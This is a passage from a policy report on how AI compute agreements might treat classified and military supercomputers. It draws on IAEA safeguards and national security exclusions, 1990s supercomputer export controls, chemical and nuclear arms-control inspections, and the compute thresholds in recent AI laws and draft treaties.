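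The operator of a selected site must supply its location, purpose and nominal capacity, much as in a compute declaration, along with its general layout and its procedures for accounting for nuclear material. But the government can ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the government's premises instead of taking a copy. The IAEA is not allowed to pass what it learns to other states, so rivals do not automatically see the details.

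### How the Additional Protocol widened the exclusion

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA's annual visits to declared facilities had missed. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state could adopt to supplement its safeguards agreement. States that adopt it must also declare fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment plants, uranium mines and the buildings around nuclear facilities. The IAEA can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, under a right called complementary access. However, it may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a particular purpose for each visit.

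The United States signed its own version in 1998, and it took effect in January 2009. Its text is nearly identical to the model, according to *Additional Protocol* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The main addition is Article 1.b, which lets the United States decline to apply the protocol where that would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance or to "locations or information associated with such activities".

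The 1980 exclusion covered only facilities, which was enough when safeguards applied to facilities containing nuclear material. The protocol also covers laboratories, workshops and paperwork, so the new exclusion had to be wider and could cover even an office that held only drawings.

Secretary of State Colin Powell sent the protocol to the President with an official article-by-article analysis (Powell 2002, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*). The analysis claims "sole discretion" for the United States in deciding when the national security exclusion applies. It also states that the country will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at sites in its civil programme, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

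The analysis also limits US declarations to unclassified activities to which the United States can give inspectors enough access to verify what it has declared. The United States therefore intends to leave a site off its list if the site is too sensitive to inspect, rather than declare it and keep inspectors out.

### Managed access

Instead of excluding a site, a government can sometimes allow managed access, in which inspectors visit under agreed restrictions. Article 7 of the protocol lets any state use managed access to protect commercial secrets, information that could help someone build a weapon, or the safety and security of a site. The restrictions must still allow the IAEA to obtain credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

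Article 1.c of the American protocol lets the United States use managed access to protect national security, a right that non-nuclear-weapon states do not have. Powell's analysis gives the example of an installation that does both unclassified civil work and national security work. Inspectors could visit the civil part if the hosts could fully protect classified information.

The United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of restrictions that staff can impose during inspections. Staff can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and switch off data indicators. They can limit the inspectors' instruments and samples to those relevant to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, they can admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

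The list specifically includes covering computers. This does little to hinder an inspector who is looking for uranium, but it would be a much greater obstacle if the inspector had come to inspect the computer.

### How Washington decides

Suppose a company under contract to the US Defense Department develops equipment for processing reactor fuel and discovers that it must report this work under the protocol. The company notifies the department's manager for the contract. Under *National security exclusion*, a defence procurement rule, the manager can then choose either a security assessment to determine whether and how the IAEA could visit, or a written justification for excluding the location.

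DoD's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (Instruction 2060.03, 2019) sets out the next steps. An official called the nuclear treaty manager sends proposed declarations from across the government to the armed services and other parts of the department, which have 60 days to identify any that would expose a defence interest. The treaty manager combines their answers and sends the list of exclusions to the Commerce Department, which runs the national database of declarations.

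If a reviewer lacks essential information, the entry stays out until the reviewer receives it. The same reviewers can exclude a purely civil facility if it is so close to a military site that inspectors could learn something about that site.

The instruction calls for managed access "to the maximum extent possible" and for exclusion only where managed access would fail. But the department declares none of its own activities under the protocol, so in practice managed access mostly helps inspectors visit civil sites near military ones.

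DoD also defines national security so broadly that very little the armed forces do would fall outside the definition. Activities of "direct" significance to national security include any current or former military activity in fields such as training, research, maintenance and staffing. Related information can qualify even if it is unclassified.

The Defense Department decides on exclusions only for its own interests. The departments of Energy, Commerce and State, the CIA and the NRC are also lead agencies under the protocol, and any of them with a national security interest has the right to invoke the exclusion without the others' agreement. At Livermore or Los Alamos, the Energy Department would make the main decision, but the Defense Department reviews the Energy Department's proposed declarations and could object.

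The President must give Congress the list of sites to be declared at least 60 days before submitting it to the IAEA, with a reason for declaring each site. He must also certify that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined that site. These requirements are in *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the part of the US Code that contains the 2006 law implementing the protocol.

The US government can still exclude a site after putting it on the list. For example, a new weapons project in the next building could lead the Defense Department to exclude a declared activity, or a facility already under safeguards, for a fixed period or indefinitely. During a visit, US officials must accompany the inspectors at all times. If defence officials on the host team conclude that the restrictions will not protect a secret, they can withhold their consent and refer the question to more senior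 officials. If the protocol's deadlines leave no time to resolve it, they must apply the exclusion by default.

### Limits on samples and secrets

In environmental sampling, one of the IAEA's most revealing methods, inspectors wipe surfaces and send the swabs to a laboratory that checks them for traces of undeclared nuclear material or activity. At a former weapons plant, such traces might reveal what workers once made there. According to Powell's analysis, the United States would use the exclusion to prevent sampling at specific locations in its current or former weapons production complex.

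The 2006 law restricts sampling everywhere else in the country as well. Before inspectors can take samples, the President must determine and report to Congress that:

- the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state
- it will not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national security significance
- the United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA, or has itself asked for the sampling

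The law also says that setting a good example or building political support for sampling abroad does not make sampling "necessary." This restriction is strange because the United States accepted the protocol largely to set an example. Congress accepted declarations of civil activities for that purpose, but not sampling.

US law gives officials less choice than the protocol does over the most sensitive sites. Article 1.c of the protocol allows managed access to locations of direct national security significance, but *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* provides that no current or former Defense or Energy Department site of such significance "shall be declared or be subject to IAEA inspection". Officials can still decide whether a site has that significance. If they decide it does, they cannot offer managed access under the protocol unless Congress changes the law.

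For information, unlike sites, the law leaves the existing secrecy rules in force, including those on Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons design. It adds no new ban on giving the IAEA classified information, but it does not permit anyone to do so either. An official who wanted to show an inspector how a weapons code worked would therefore need authority from another source.

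### Can the IAEA contest an exclusion?

The IAEA can ask questions about an American exclusion but has no practical way to overturn it. Under Article 19 of the 1980 agreement, either side can demand consultations about how to interpret or apply the text. If consultations fail to settle a dispute, Article 21 lets either side take it to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding.

In theory, the IAEA could ask those arbitrators whether an omitted facility really had direct national security significance, but it would probably lose. Article 1 lets the United States add and remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", so the arbitrators would have little basis for overruling its judgement. The United States also claims sole discretion under the Additional Protocol, which makes its position even clearer, although the phrase "sole discretion" comes from the official analysis.

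If the IAEA's board finds that the United States has not complied with the agreement, the board can demand a remedy and then take the measures in the agency's founding statute. But exercising a right that the agreement grants is not a breach, so the board would need evidence of something else, such as the removal of material from a selected site without the required notice.

The Soviet agreement gives the IAEA even less power than the American one. A dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides consent. The board can demand a remedy if the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been improperly withdrawn from a selected site, whereas the American agreement allows this for any non-compliance. Neither ground covers a site that Moscow never listed.

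A request to visit an unlisted location is no more likely to succeed. The protocol allows the IAEA to request samples from any location it specifies, but according to Powell's analysis, the United States will refuse if it decides that national security is at stake. The United States has also told the IAEA that it expects a chance to clear up any question before inspectors ask for access.

### What happened in practice

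The United States listed more than 200 eligible facilities when the agreement took effect in December 1980. They included plants licensed by the NRC and some belonging to the Energy Department. Early the next year, the IAEA selected only three of them for full safeguards, two commercial reactors and a factory that made reactor fuel.

The IAEA could also choose sites for a lighter regime, under which they submitted design information and accounts but had no routine inspections. It chose two more fuel factories for this regime in early 1982. Until 1988, it changed the sites it selected for full safeguards about every two years, each time taking a different fuel factory and two power reactors. This spread the burden among competing firms, as the agreement intended. By the end of 1984, every American commercial factory making fuel for power reactors had been under one of the two regimes.

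Some of the selected sites were sensitive. In 1983 the United States listed a gas centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where the Energy Department planned to enrich uranium with technology that can also produce material for bombs. Inspectors could still make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The department cancelled the project in June 1985, removed the nuclear material in July and took the plant off the list. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation gives no security reason for the plant's removal from the list.

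Safeguards later extended to parts of the US weapons complex. In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would submit nuclear material it no longer needed for defence. The IAEA then applied safeguards to highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Inspectors can therefore be allowed to check material at a weapons site, provided that the government can separate it from the secret work. Because this material was surplus, checking it revealed less about current weapons than checking material in use would have.

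These numbers do not measure how often the United States has used the exclusion. The IAEA receives a list of the sites it may inspect, but not of the ones officials left out. Congress must receive reasons for each site that the President declares under the protocol or removes from the declaration, but the law requires no similar explanation for a site that was never declared. DoD keeps a consolidated record of its exclusions and sends it to senior officials, but outsiders could not reconstruct that record from the declarations.

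### The complaint of unequal treatment

Commercial fairness was the main issue in 1967. When an IAEA committee negotiated the model protocol in 1996 and 1997, non-nuclear-weapon states also objected to the principle that five countries could choose their own obligations. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the argument from the committee's records.

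Egypt wanted the preamble to call for safeguards that applied "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner". Brazil objected to letting states choose which measures to accept. Australia made the more modest request that each nuclear-weapon state consult the IAEA before making that choice. China and Russia opposed even that. The chairman called the phrase on consultation useful but not essential and left it out. This disappointed Japan, which pointed out that the agency could always start such consultations itself.

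The non-nuclear-weapon states had some leverage, because the protocol depended on their consent. Japan and Germany insisted on "a certain degree of parallelism", meaning that the five nuclear-weapon states would have to make commitments of their own. In May 1997, before the IAEA's board approved the text, each of the five told the board what it would accept. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that there would have been no consensus without those statements.

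The American offer was the broadest and the slowest to take effect. President Clinton promised to accept the whole protocol except where it involved information or locations of direct national security significance. The Senate did not consent until 2004, and Congress passed the implementing law in 2006. China and Russia made narrower offers, which also led to formal agreements. China's protocol is an April 2002 addendum to the IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988 Between the People's Republic of China*, and Russia's is a January 2008 addendum to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985*.

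Russia answered the complaint by arguing that monitoring the nuclear-weapon states' vast number of nuclear facilities would cost too much. France said that uniform terms were impossible because some of the five kept civil and military work apart while others mixed them. Spain, which has no nuclear weapons, added that the IAEA could discover a clandestine programme only in a country that had promised not to have one, since secret weapons work elsewhere was not a violation.

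Spain's point explains why the IAEA does not need to search American weapons laboratories for undeclared plutonium, but not why each state should decide alone which civil measures to accept. Cost does not explain this well either, since the IAEA had already shown in the United States that it could inspect a few sites from a long list.

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better reason for some secrecy, because it forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors come from many countries, and one who learned how a warhead worked could take that knowledge home. The model protocol therefore calls for nuclear-weapon states to accept only measures consistent with Article I. This reasoning justifies keeping weapons designs and the means of making them secret, but it would not justify hiding a military training ground or a staff list, both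 of which the Defense Department's definition is broad enough to cover.

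## Have states accepted monitoring of secret sites or supercomputers before?

States have let foreign inspectors into missile bases and chemical weapons depots, and some buyers of American supercomputers agreed to let outsiders check the programs they ran. None of these arrangements gave a rival access to a computer in use for nuclear weapons work. The conditions on exported supercomputers are the closest precedent for monitoring declared machines, but American officials wrote them largely to keep computers out of foreign weapons programmes.

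| Arrangement | What states disclosed | What stayed hidden | Why they accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer safeguards | The site, users, programs and logs of an imported machine | Work on home-built and smaller computers | The buyer wanted the machine |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Chemical weapons, the plants that made them and some civilian chemical plants | Unrelated secrets at inspected sites | Every member gave up the same weapons |
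| New START (2011) | Numbers and locations of long-range missiles, launchers and bombers | Warhead designs and stored warheads | Both sides had equal limits and inspection rights |
| Partial test ban (1963) | Nothing | Underground tests | Each side could detect the banned tests by itself |
| Comprehensive test ban (1996, not in force) | Data from monitoring stations | Simulation and non-explosive experiments | Laboratories could maintain weapons without exploding them |

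### What the United States asked of buyers

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States sold its fastest computers to some countries only if the buyer accepted security conditions. The Bureau of Export Administration set them out in a rule of January 1996, which measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to send anything above 7,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. For military buyers and weapons programmes there, the threshold was 2,000. (An H100 performs over 100,000 times as many operations per second as a 7,000 MTOPS machine, although the two measures count operations differently.)

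Officials could make an export licence depend on a safeguard plan that the buyer signed and its government certified. They chose the conditions for each sale from a list that later became Supplement 3 to Part 742 of the export regulations. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a US House select committee's report on technology transfers to China, counts 36 conditions on the list.

The strictest plans required the machine to be in one secure building, with no connection to outside computers unless the bureau agreed. Security staff controlled who entered the computer room and who received an account. Citizens of seven embargoed countries could not use the machine without the bureau's permission.

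Programs went through two stages. In development mode, a researcher could write and test code once staff had checked that its purpose matched the licence. Before the program could use the machine's full resources, the security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had to certify it, and the researcher could not change it afterwards. The operating system recorded how each certified program behaved. If a weather centre's monsoon model began to use the processor and memory in a different pattern, for example, staff would have a reason to investigate. Staff also read the usage logs every day, kept them for at least a year and could stop a job to inspect its output.

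The buyer's security staff did most of this work. Employees of the American manufacturer guided them and were present for important steps, such as opening accounts and certifying programs. Together they sent monthly reports, which the bureau estimated would take half an hour each. A consultant approved by both governments audited the site every three months at the buyer's expense.

After delivery, only the manufacturer's employees could maintain the computer, change the operating system's source code or access the spare parts. If the buyer broke the rules, the US government could stop the supply of parts.

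### India's two Crays

India accepted safeguards on an American Cray supercomputer before the 1996 list existed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. The two governments signed the following October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. By then India had settled for a single-processor machine instead of the two-processor model it wanted. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) recounts that the computer went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and remained under direct American security there until 1994.

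India had few other places to buy a supercomputer. American companies led the market, and Japan, their main competitor, had coordinated its export controls with the United States since 1984. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, describes this arrangement.

There is some evidence that the controls worked. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, who describes Indian press reports that the centre had turned away defence scientists. They wanted to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the reports as proof that its safeguards were sufficient. But these scientists had apparently stated their purpose openly, and missile work presented as meteorology would have been harder to detect.

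A second sale collapsed in December 1992, when India withdrew its order for a $10 million Cray built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials had argued for two years over how to prevent the machine's use for nuclear weapons and missiles. India had meanwhile spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered. India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. According to GAO, India refused to let US Energy Department officials test the Param's performance.

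Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, thought that forcing India to build its own computer vindicated American policy, while Cray's representative complained that the policy had created a competitor. Both may have been right, but the United States had also lost its chance to monitor the work. According to American officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the same institute anyway in 1996.

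### China's conditions on inspection

China had much more bargaining power than India. It had refused American checks on exported computers since the early 1980s, on grounds of sovereignty, yet American companies kept selling to it. *High Performance Computers* estimates that China may have received about 600 machines above 2,000 MTOPS between 1996 and the autumn of 1998.

In June 1998 China agreed to allow checks on computers exported to it, but it treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that a Chinese ministry do the checking. American diplomats could attend only if invited. The agreement excluded computers exported before it took effect, and no check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. By 12 November, officials had completed one check and had another pending. The House committee, which was very critical of the sales, called the terms "wholly inadequate".

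A case from the year before had shown the need for better checks. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, someone resold it to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", supposedly a college. When American officials inquired, China's trade ministry at first denied any military connection. It later said the institute did not exist and the real buyer was a company with military ties. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997. Officials had traced it through questions and diplomatic contacts, without any right to inspect the site.

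### How well the checks worked

American inspectors could usually establish where a computer was, but not how it was being used. A companion report with the same title (GAO 1998) found that visits after delivery confirmed only that the machine was present. The visiting officials had no computer training, and experts at the Energy Department's laboratories said that an operator could easily hide how a machine was used. Specialists could have learned more from the machine's internal data, but this would have been expensive and intrusive.

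The stricter conditions had also fallen out of use. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they might once have reviewed computer logs but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for enforcing a safeguard plan, which left companies to report their own customers.

Even the simple visits covered only a minority of machines. Congress had required a check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to the countries of concern. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), officials completed 104 of the 390 checks required for exports in fiscal year 1998. All 104 were favourable, but one unfinished inquiry had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the unchecked machines were in China, so the 104 results were a poor guide to the rest.

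Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials carry out these checks either, but had their own officials do them and pass on the results. The United States apparently accepted this from allies, but a rival's report on its own computers would be much less reassuring.

By 1994, engineers were developing three tools to make monitoring less dependent on visits: an operating system that would run only approved programs, a tamper-resistant recorder like an aircraft's black box, and software that would stop working unless the manufacturer renewed it. None had proved both cheap and hard to evade, and officials doubted that buyers would adopt them widely.

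The most secret sites sometimes escaped monitoring altogether. An American committee initially opposed the sale of a Cray supercomputer to a classified Israeli military site because inspectors could not enter the site. The government then raised the threshold at which a computer needed a security plan, and the Cray fell below the new threshold. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* quotes a Cray official calling the site a "black hole".

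In a dispute about computer sales to Israeli universities, the Energy Department preferred a large shared Cray to smaller in-house computers because it thought bomb work would be easier to detect on the Cray. An official quoted in Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* disagreed and thought safeguards could not work when so many people had access.

The Commerce Department deleted Supplement 3 in April 2006 but moved the requirement for a safeguard plan to another part of the regulations. CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations still includes that requirement. The standard plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* still requires buyers to keep two years of usage records and accept inspections at short notice.

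### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

Russia's weapons laboratories obtained American computers in the 1990s despite these rules. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations over sales to Arzamas-16, one of the two laboratories that design Russian warheads. It paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed. American investigators were also examining whether Silicon Graphics had broken the law by selling computers to the other laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, according to *High Performance Computers*.

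The Energy Department judged that such computers would help Russia less than China, because Russia had carried out far more nuclear tests. GAO notes that the computers could still increase Russia's confidence in its existing weapons. American laboratories were buying supercomputers for the same purpose.

A safeguard plan would have been a poor solution for Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The standard plan forbids using the computer to design, develop or produce any nuclear explosive device, so the laboratory could have complied only by not using the machine for its main work. If the United States had allowed that work and monitored it, the manufacturer's employees would have been reviewing Russian weapons codes. A foreign supplier can demand such access because it can refuse the sale. Livermore and China's leading centres now buy their machines from domestic suppliers, so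 a rival has no comparable sale to refuse.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites than any other agreement discussed here. Members declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations. They have worked at military depots in the United States and Russia while both countries destroyed their stocks.

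Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, including at a military base or weapons laboratory. The host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The convention has no general national security exclusion like the one in the American agreements with the IAEA.

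The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access. The host can cover papers and equipment, as in IAEA visits, and can also offer inspectors a random selection of rooms. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, a laboratory that refuses to open a room full of missile guidance equipment might let inspectors test the air outlet and the drains, and show them that the room lacks the ventilation needed for work with nerve agents.

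This works because inspectors are looking for specific chemicals. They can set their instruments to report only those on the treaty's list, which hides the rest of a sample's composition. Nerve agents and their breakdown products can also stay on surfaces after cleaning, which matters because the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. In that time, a computer's operator could stop a training run and delete the files.

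Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) add in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of AI chips can train both a medical model and one that carries out cyberattacks.

American law allows inspectors less than the convention does. The 1998 act that implements the convention lets the President refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories. The convention does not allow a host to refuse, so a President could obey domestic law and still break the treaty. Other governments therefore have little assurance of access to Livermore if they ask for it.

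No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Even in Syria, where investigators concluded that the government had used chemical weapons, the OPCW relied on special missions instead. A request requires one government to accuse another, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and perhaps invite retaliation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that states do not invoke such rights against a violator backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no state has to make the accusation.

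The right to request a challenge inspection has never been used, though it may have discouraged some cheating. Nobody knows how a nuclear weapons laboratory would respond to a real request. Inspectors have practised at sites whose owners volunteered, but a host with something to hide might behave differently.

Governments could accept such broad access partly because they had agreed to give up chemical weapons entirely. A defence laboratory might have many secrets, but it could no longer legitimately hide a working chemical arsenal. Most AI agreements would still allow classified supercomputers, and their owners would want to keep much of what the machines do secret indefinitely.

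### What New START counted and what it covered up

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, let inspectors count nuclear warheads without learning how they worked. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged data on numbers, types and locations every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, so a Russian inspector could compare a missile at an American base with its entry in the database.

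Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts showed them its front section with the objects inside covered. If the hosts had declared three warheads, the inspectors expected to count three covered objects. If the hosts said another object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

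The negotiators agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead, even though some could carry many more. This made the total less accurate but spared both sides inspections of bomber weapons. A compute agreement could similarly assign each El Capitan-type accelerator a fixed number of H100-equivalents, so that inspectors would need to count the chips but not measure their speed.

The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it gave inspectors no access to the weapons laboratories. Its monitoring depended on large objects that satellites could also see. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence systems that a state uses to check compliance with an agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found ten such promises, all in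 bilateral agreements.

An earlier agreement shows that states can tolerate inspectors for years if the terms are equal. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the arrangement lasted thirteen years. Neither team needed to see the production lines, because a banned missile would have had to pass through the gate. Watching the gate would not work as well for AI, because a finished model can leave a building on a small disk.

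New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and data exchanges ended that year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its terms allowed. Even a well-tested system for protecting warhead secrets therefore depended on the political relationship between the United States and Russia.

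### Underground tests and the 1963 treaty

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had tried to ban underground tests too, but could not agree on inspections. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Moscow regarded inspections as an opportunity for espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the United States asked for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

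Daley points out that each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the result of a technical calculation. Even seven visits could have checked only a small fraction of the earthquakes in a country as large as the Soviet Union. One known way to cheat was to explode a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffled the shock. Opponents of a full ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters emphasised the digging required and the risk of being caught.

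The negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests, which required inspectors, out of the ban. The remaining ban was easy to check from outside because explosions in the open release radioactive debris and other signals that travel far. The two powers carried out hundreds of underground tests over the following decades. The treaty reduced fallout, but it did not stop either side from developing new weapons.

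An AI agreement that covered company data centres but left out classified machines would make a trade similar to the one in the 1963 test ban treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty openly permitted underground tests, so there was no doubt about whether they were violations. An agreement that banned large training runs everywhere but gave inspectors no access to classified machines would leave states unsure whether those machines were being used for banned runs.

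### The 1996 test ban and the freedom to simulate

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, but does not restrict computers, so laboratories may simulate detonations without limit. The treaty is not yet in force because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

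Better monitoring helped make the wider ban possible. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the treaty's verification system. That system was designed to have 337 facilities, including seismic stations and laboratories that look for radioactive particles. The treaty also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, with managed access to protect secrets, but only after it enters into force.

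Simulation made the nuclear test ban easier for weapons laboratories to accept, and the ban made supercomputers more important to them. The US Energy Department concluded that China, which had carried out far fewer tests than the United States or Russia, would need powerful computers more than any other country if it complied with the ban. According to *High Performance Computers*, a full three-dimensional weapons model requires a million MTOPS or more. The fastest American computers sold to China by 1998 had about a hundredth of that performance.

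Washington was asking China to give up nuclear testing while restricting the computers that would replace it. An AI agreement could create the same conflict for all the nuclear-weapon states. A government that had stopped testing because it could rely on simulation would see a limit on its weapons computers as a threat to its arsenal, even if the other side cared only about AI.

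## What do AI laws and draft AI agreements say about state and military computers?

AI laws mostly don't cover military and national security work, but researchers' draft agreements tend to include it. MIRI's draft agreement would cover every supercomputer, classified or not, with concessions only in how inspectors check the sensitive ones.

### National security in AI law

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) is a treaty open to states outside Europe. The United States signed it in September 2024, while China took no part in the negotiations. The convention is meant to protect people from harmful uses of AI but does not regulate computers themselves.

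Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence matters unconditionally. It also excludes most research on AI systems that are not yet available for use. A training run at a weapons laboratory could therefore fall outside the convention on any of these three grounds.

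Article 2 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a similar exclusion. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a defence ministry lent a military system to a civilian hospital, the Act would cover the hospital's use, because the system would no longer be used exclusively for those purposes.

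The Act does contain a computing threshold. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, because the law presumes that such a model could pose risks across the whole EU. But this duty applies only to models that a provider puts on the market, so a French weapons laboratory that trained a larger model for its own secret work would not have to notify the Commission. The Act also doesn't require any provider to declare the computer it used.

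### The lapsed American reporting plan

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained the closest thing to a compute declaration in American policy. It required the Commerce Department to make "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" report any very large computing cluster they owned or were acquiring, including its location and total computing power. The reports would have gone to the American government, not to other states. The department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules were final.

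The order did not list federal agencies among those required to report, but did not expressly exempt them either. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so a lawyer could have argued that "other organizations or entities" covered the operator of a weapons computer. But the order dealt with AI in national security systems mainly through a separate presidential memorandum, which suggests that its drafters intended the reporting rule for companies.

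The question would have made little difference to the machines in service. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training in a single data centre. El Capitan, the largest weapons computer in the United States, has a peak of 4.4 × 10¹⁹ at 16-bit precision and about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ at 8-bit precision, so it would have been just below the threshold. A company would have needed about 50,000 H100s to reach the threshold at 8-bit precision.

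### "Every supercomputer"

MIRI's draft sets a far lower threshold. Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or with more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together or have connections between machines that exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. The draft's examples range from three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building to "every supercomputer".

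The rule about chips in the same place could cover even small systems. Livermore's classified language model runs on only four H100s, but they would count as part of a larger cluster if they are in the same building as a larger set of AI chips.

The memory test also means that some machines exceed the limit with fewer accelerators. It takes 17 of El Capitan's MI300A accelerators to exceed the limit by speed but only 11 by memory, because each has 128 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80. Scher and colleagues added this test to stop developers from spreading a prohibited training run over many clusters, each just small enough to escape monitoring.

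Machines built from ordinary processors are a harder case. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude such processors from their study of hidden AI sites. A treaty that did the same would miss Crossroads at Los Alamos, as well as OceanLight and LineShine, two of China's most powerful known computers.

MIRI's draft could cover all three. Its definition of AI chips allows for hardware that was not designed for AI but works well enough when repurposed, and its notes say the test is whether chips "could be configured for training or running AIs". About 287 of OceanLight's processors would together exceed the draft's limit on speed. For the memory limit, 14 might be enough, but only if the memory attached to an ordinary processor counts as "accelerator memory", which the draft does not specify. Negotiators would have to decide, since the broader reading could bring in many banks and web hosting companies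 that have never trained a model.

### Why 16 chips, 10²² and 10²⁴

Scher and colleagues chose the three limits by considering what amateurs own, what inspectors can find and which models seem dangerous, so the limits have little to do with government supercomputers.

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately cautious. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. They set the limit slightly below the amount used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

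Part of the margin allows for better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that now takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research on training methods, because better methods would steadily weaken a fixed limit.

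Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to pass that threshold by accident, and models trained with that much computation have so far seemed harmless. By monitoring training above the threshold, inspectors would also see whether developers were getting more out of the same computation despite the research restrictions.

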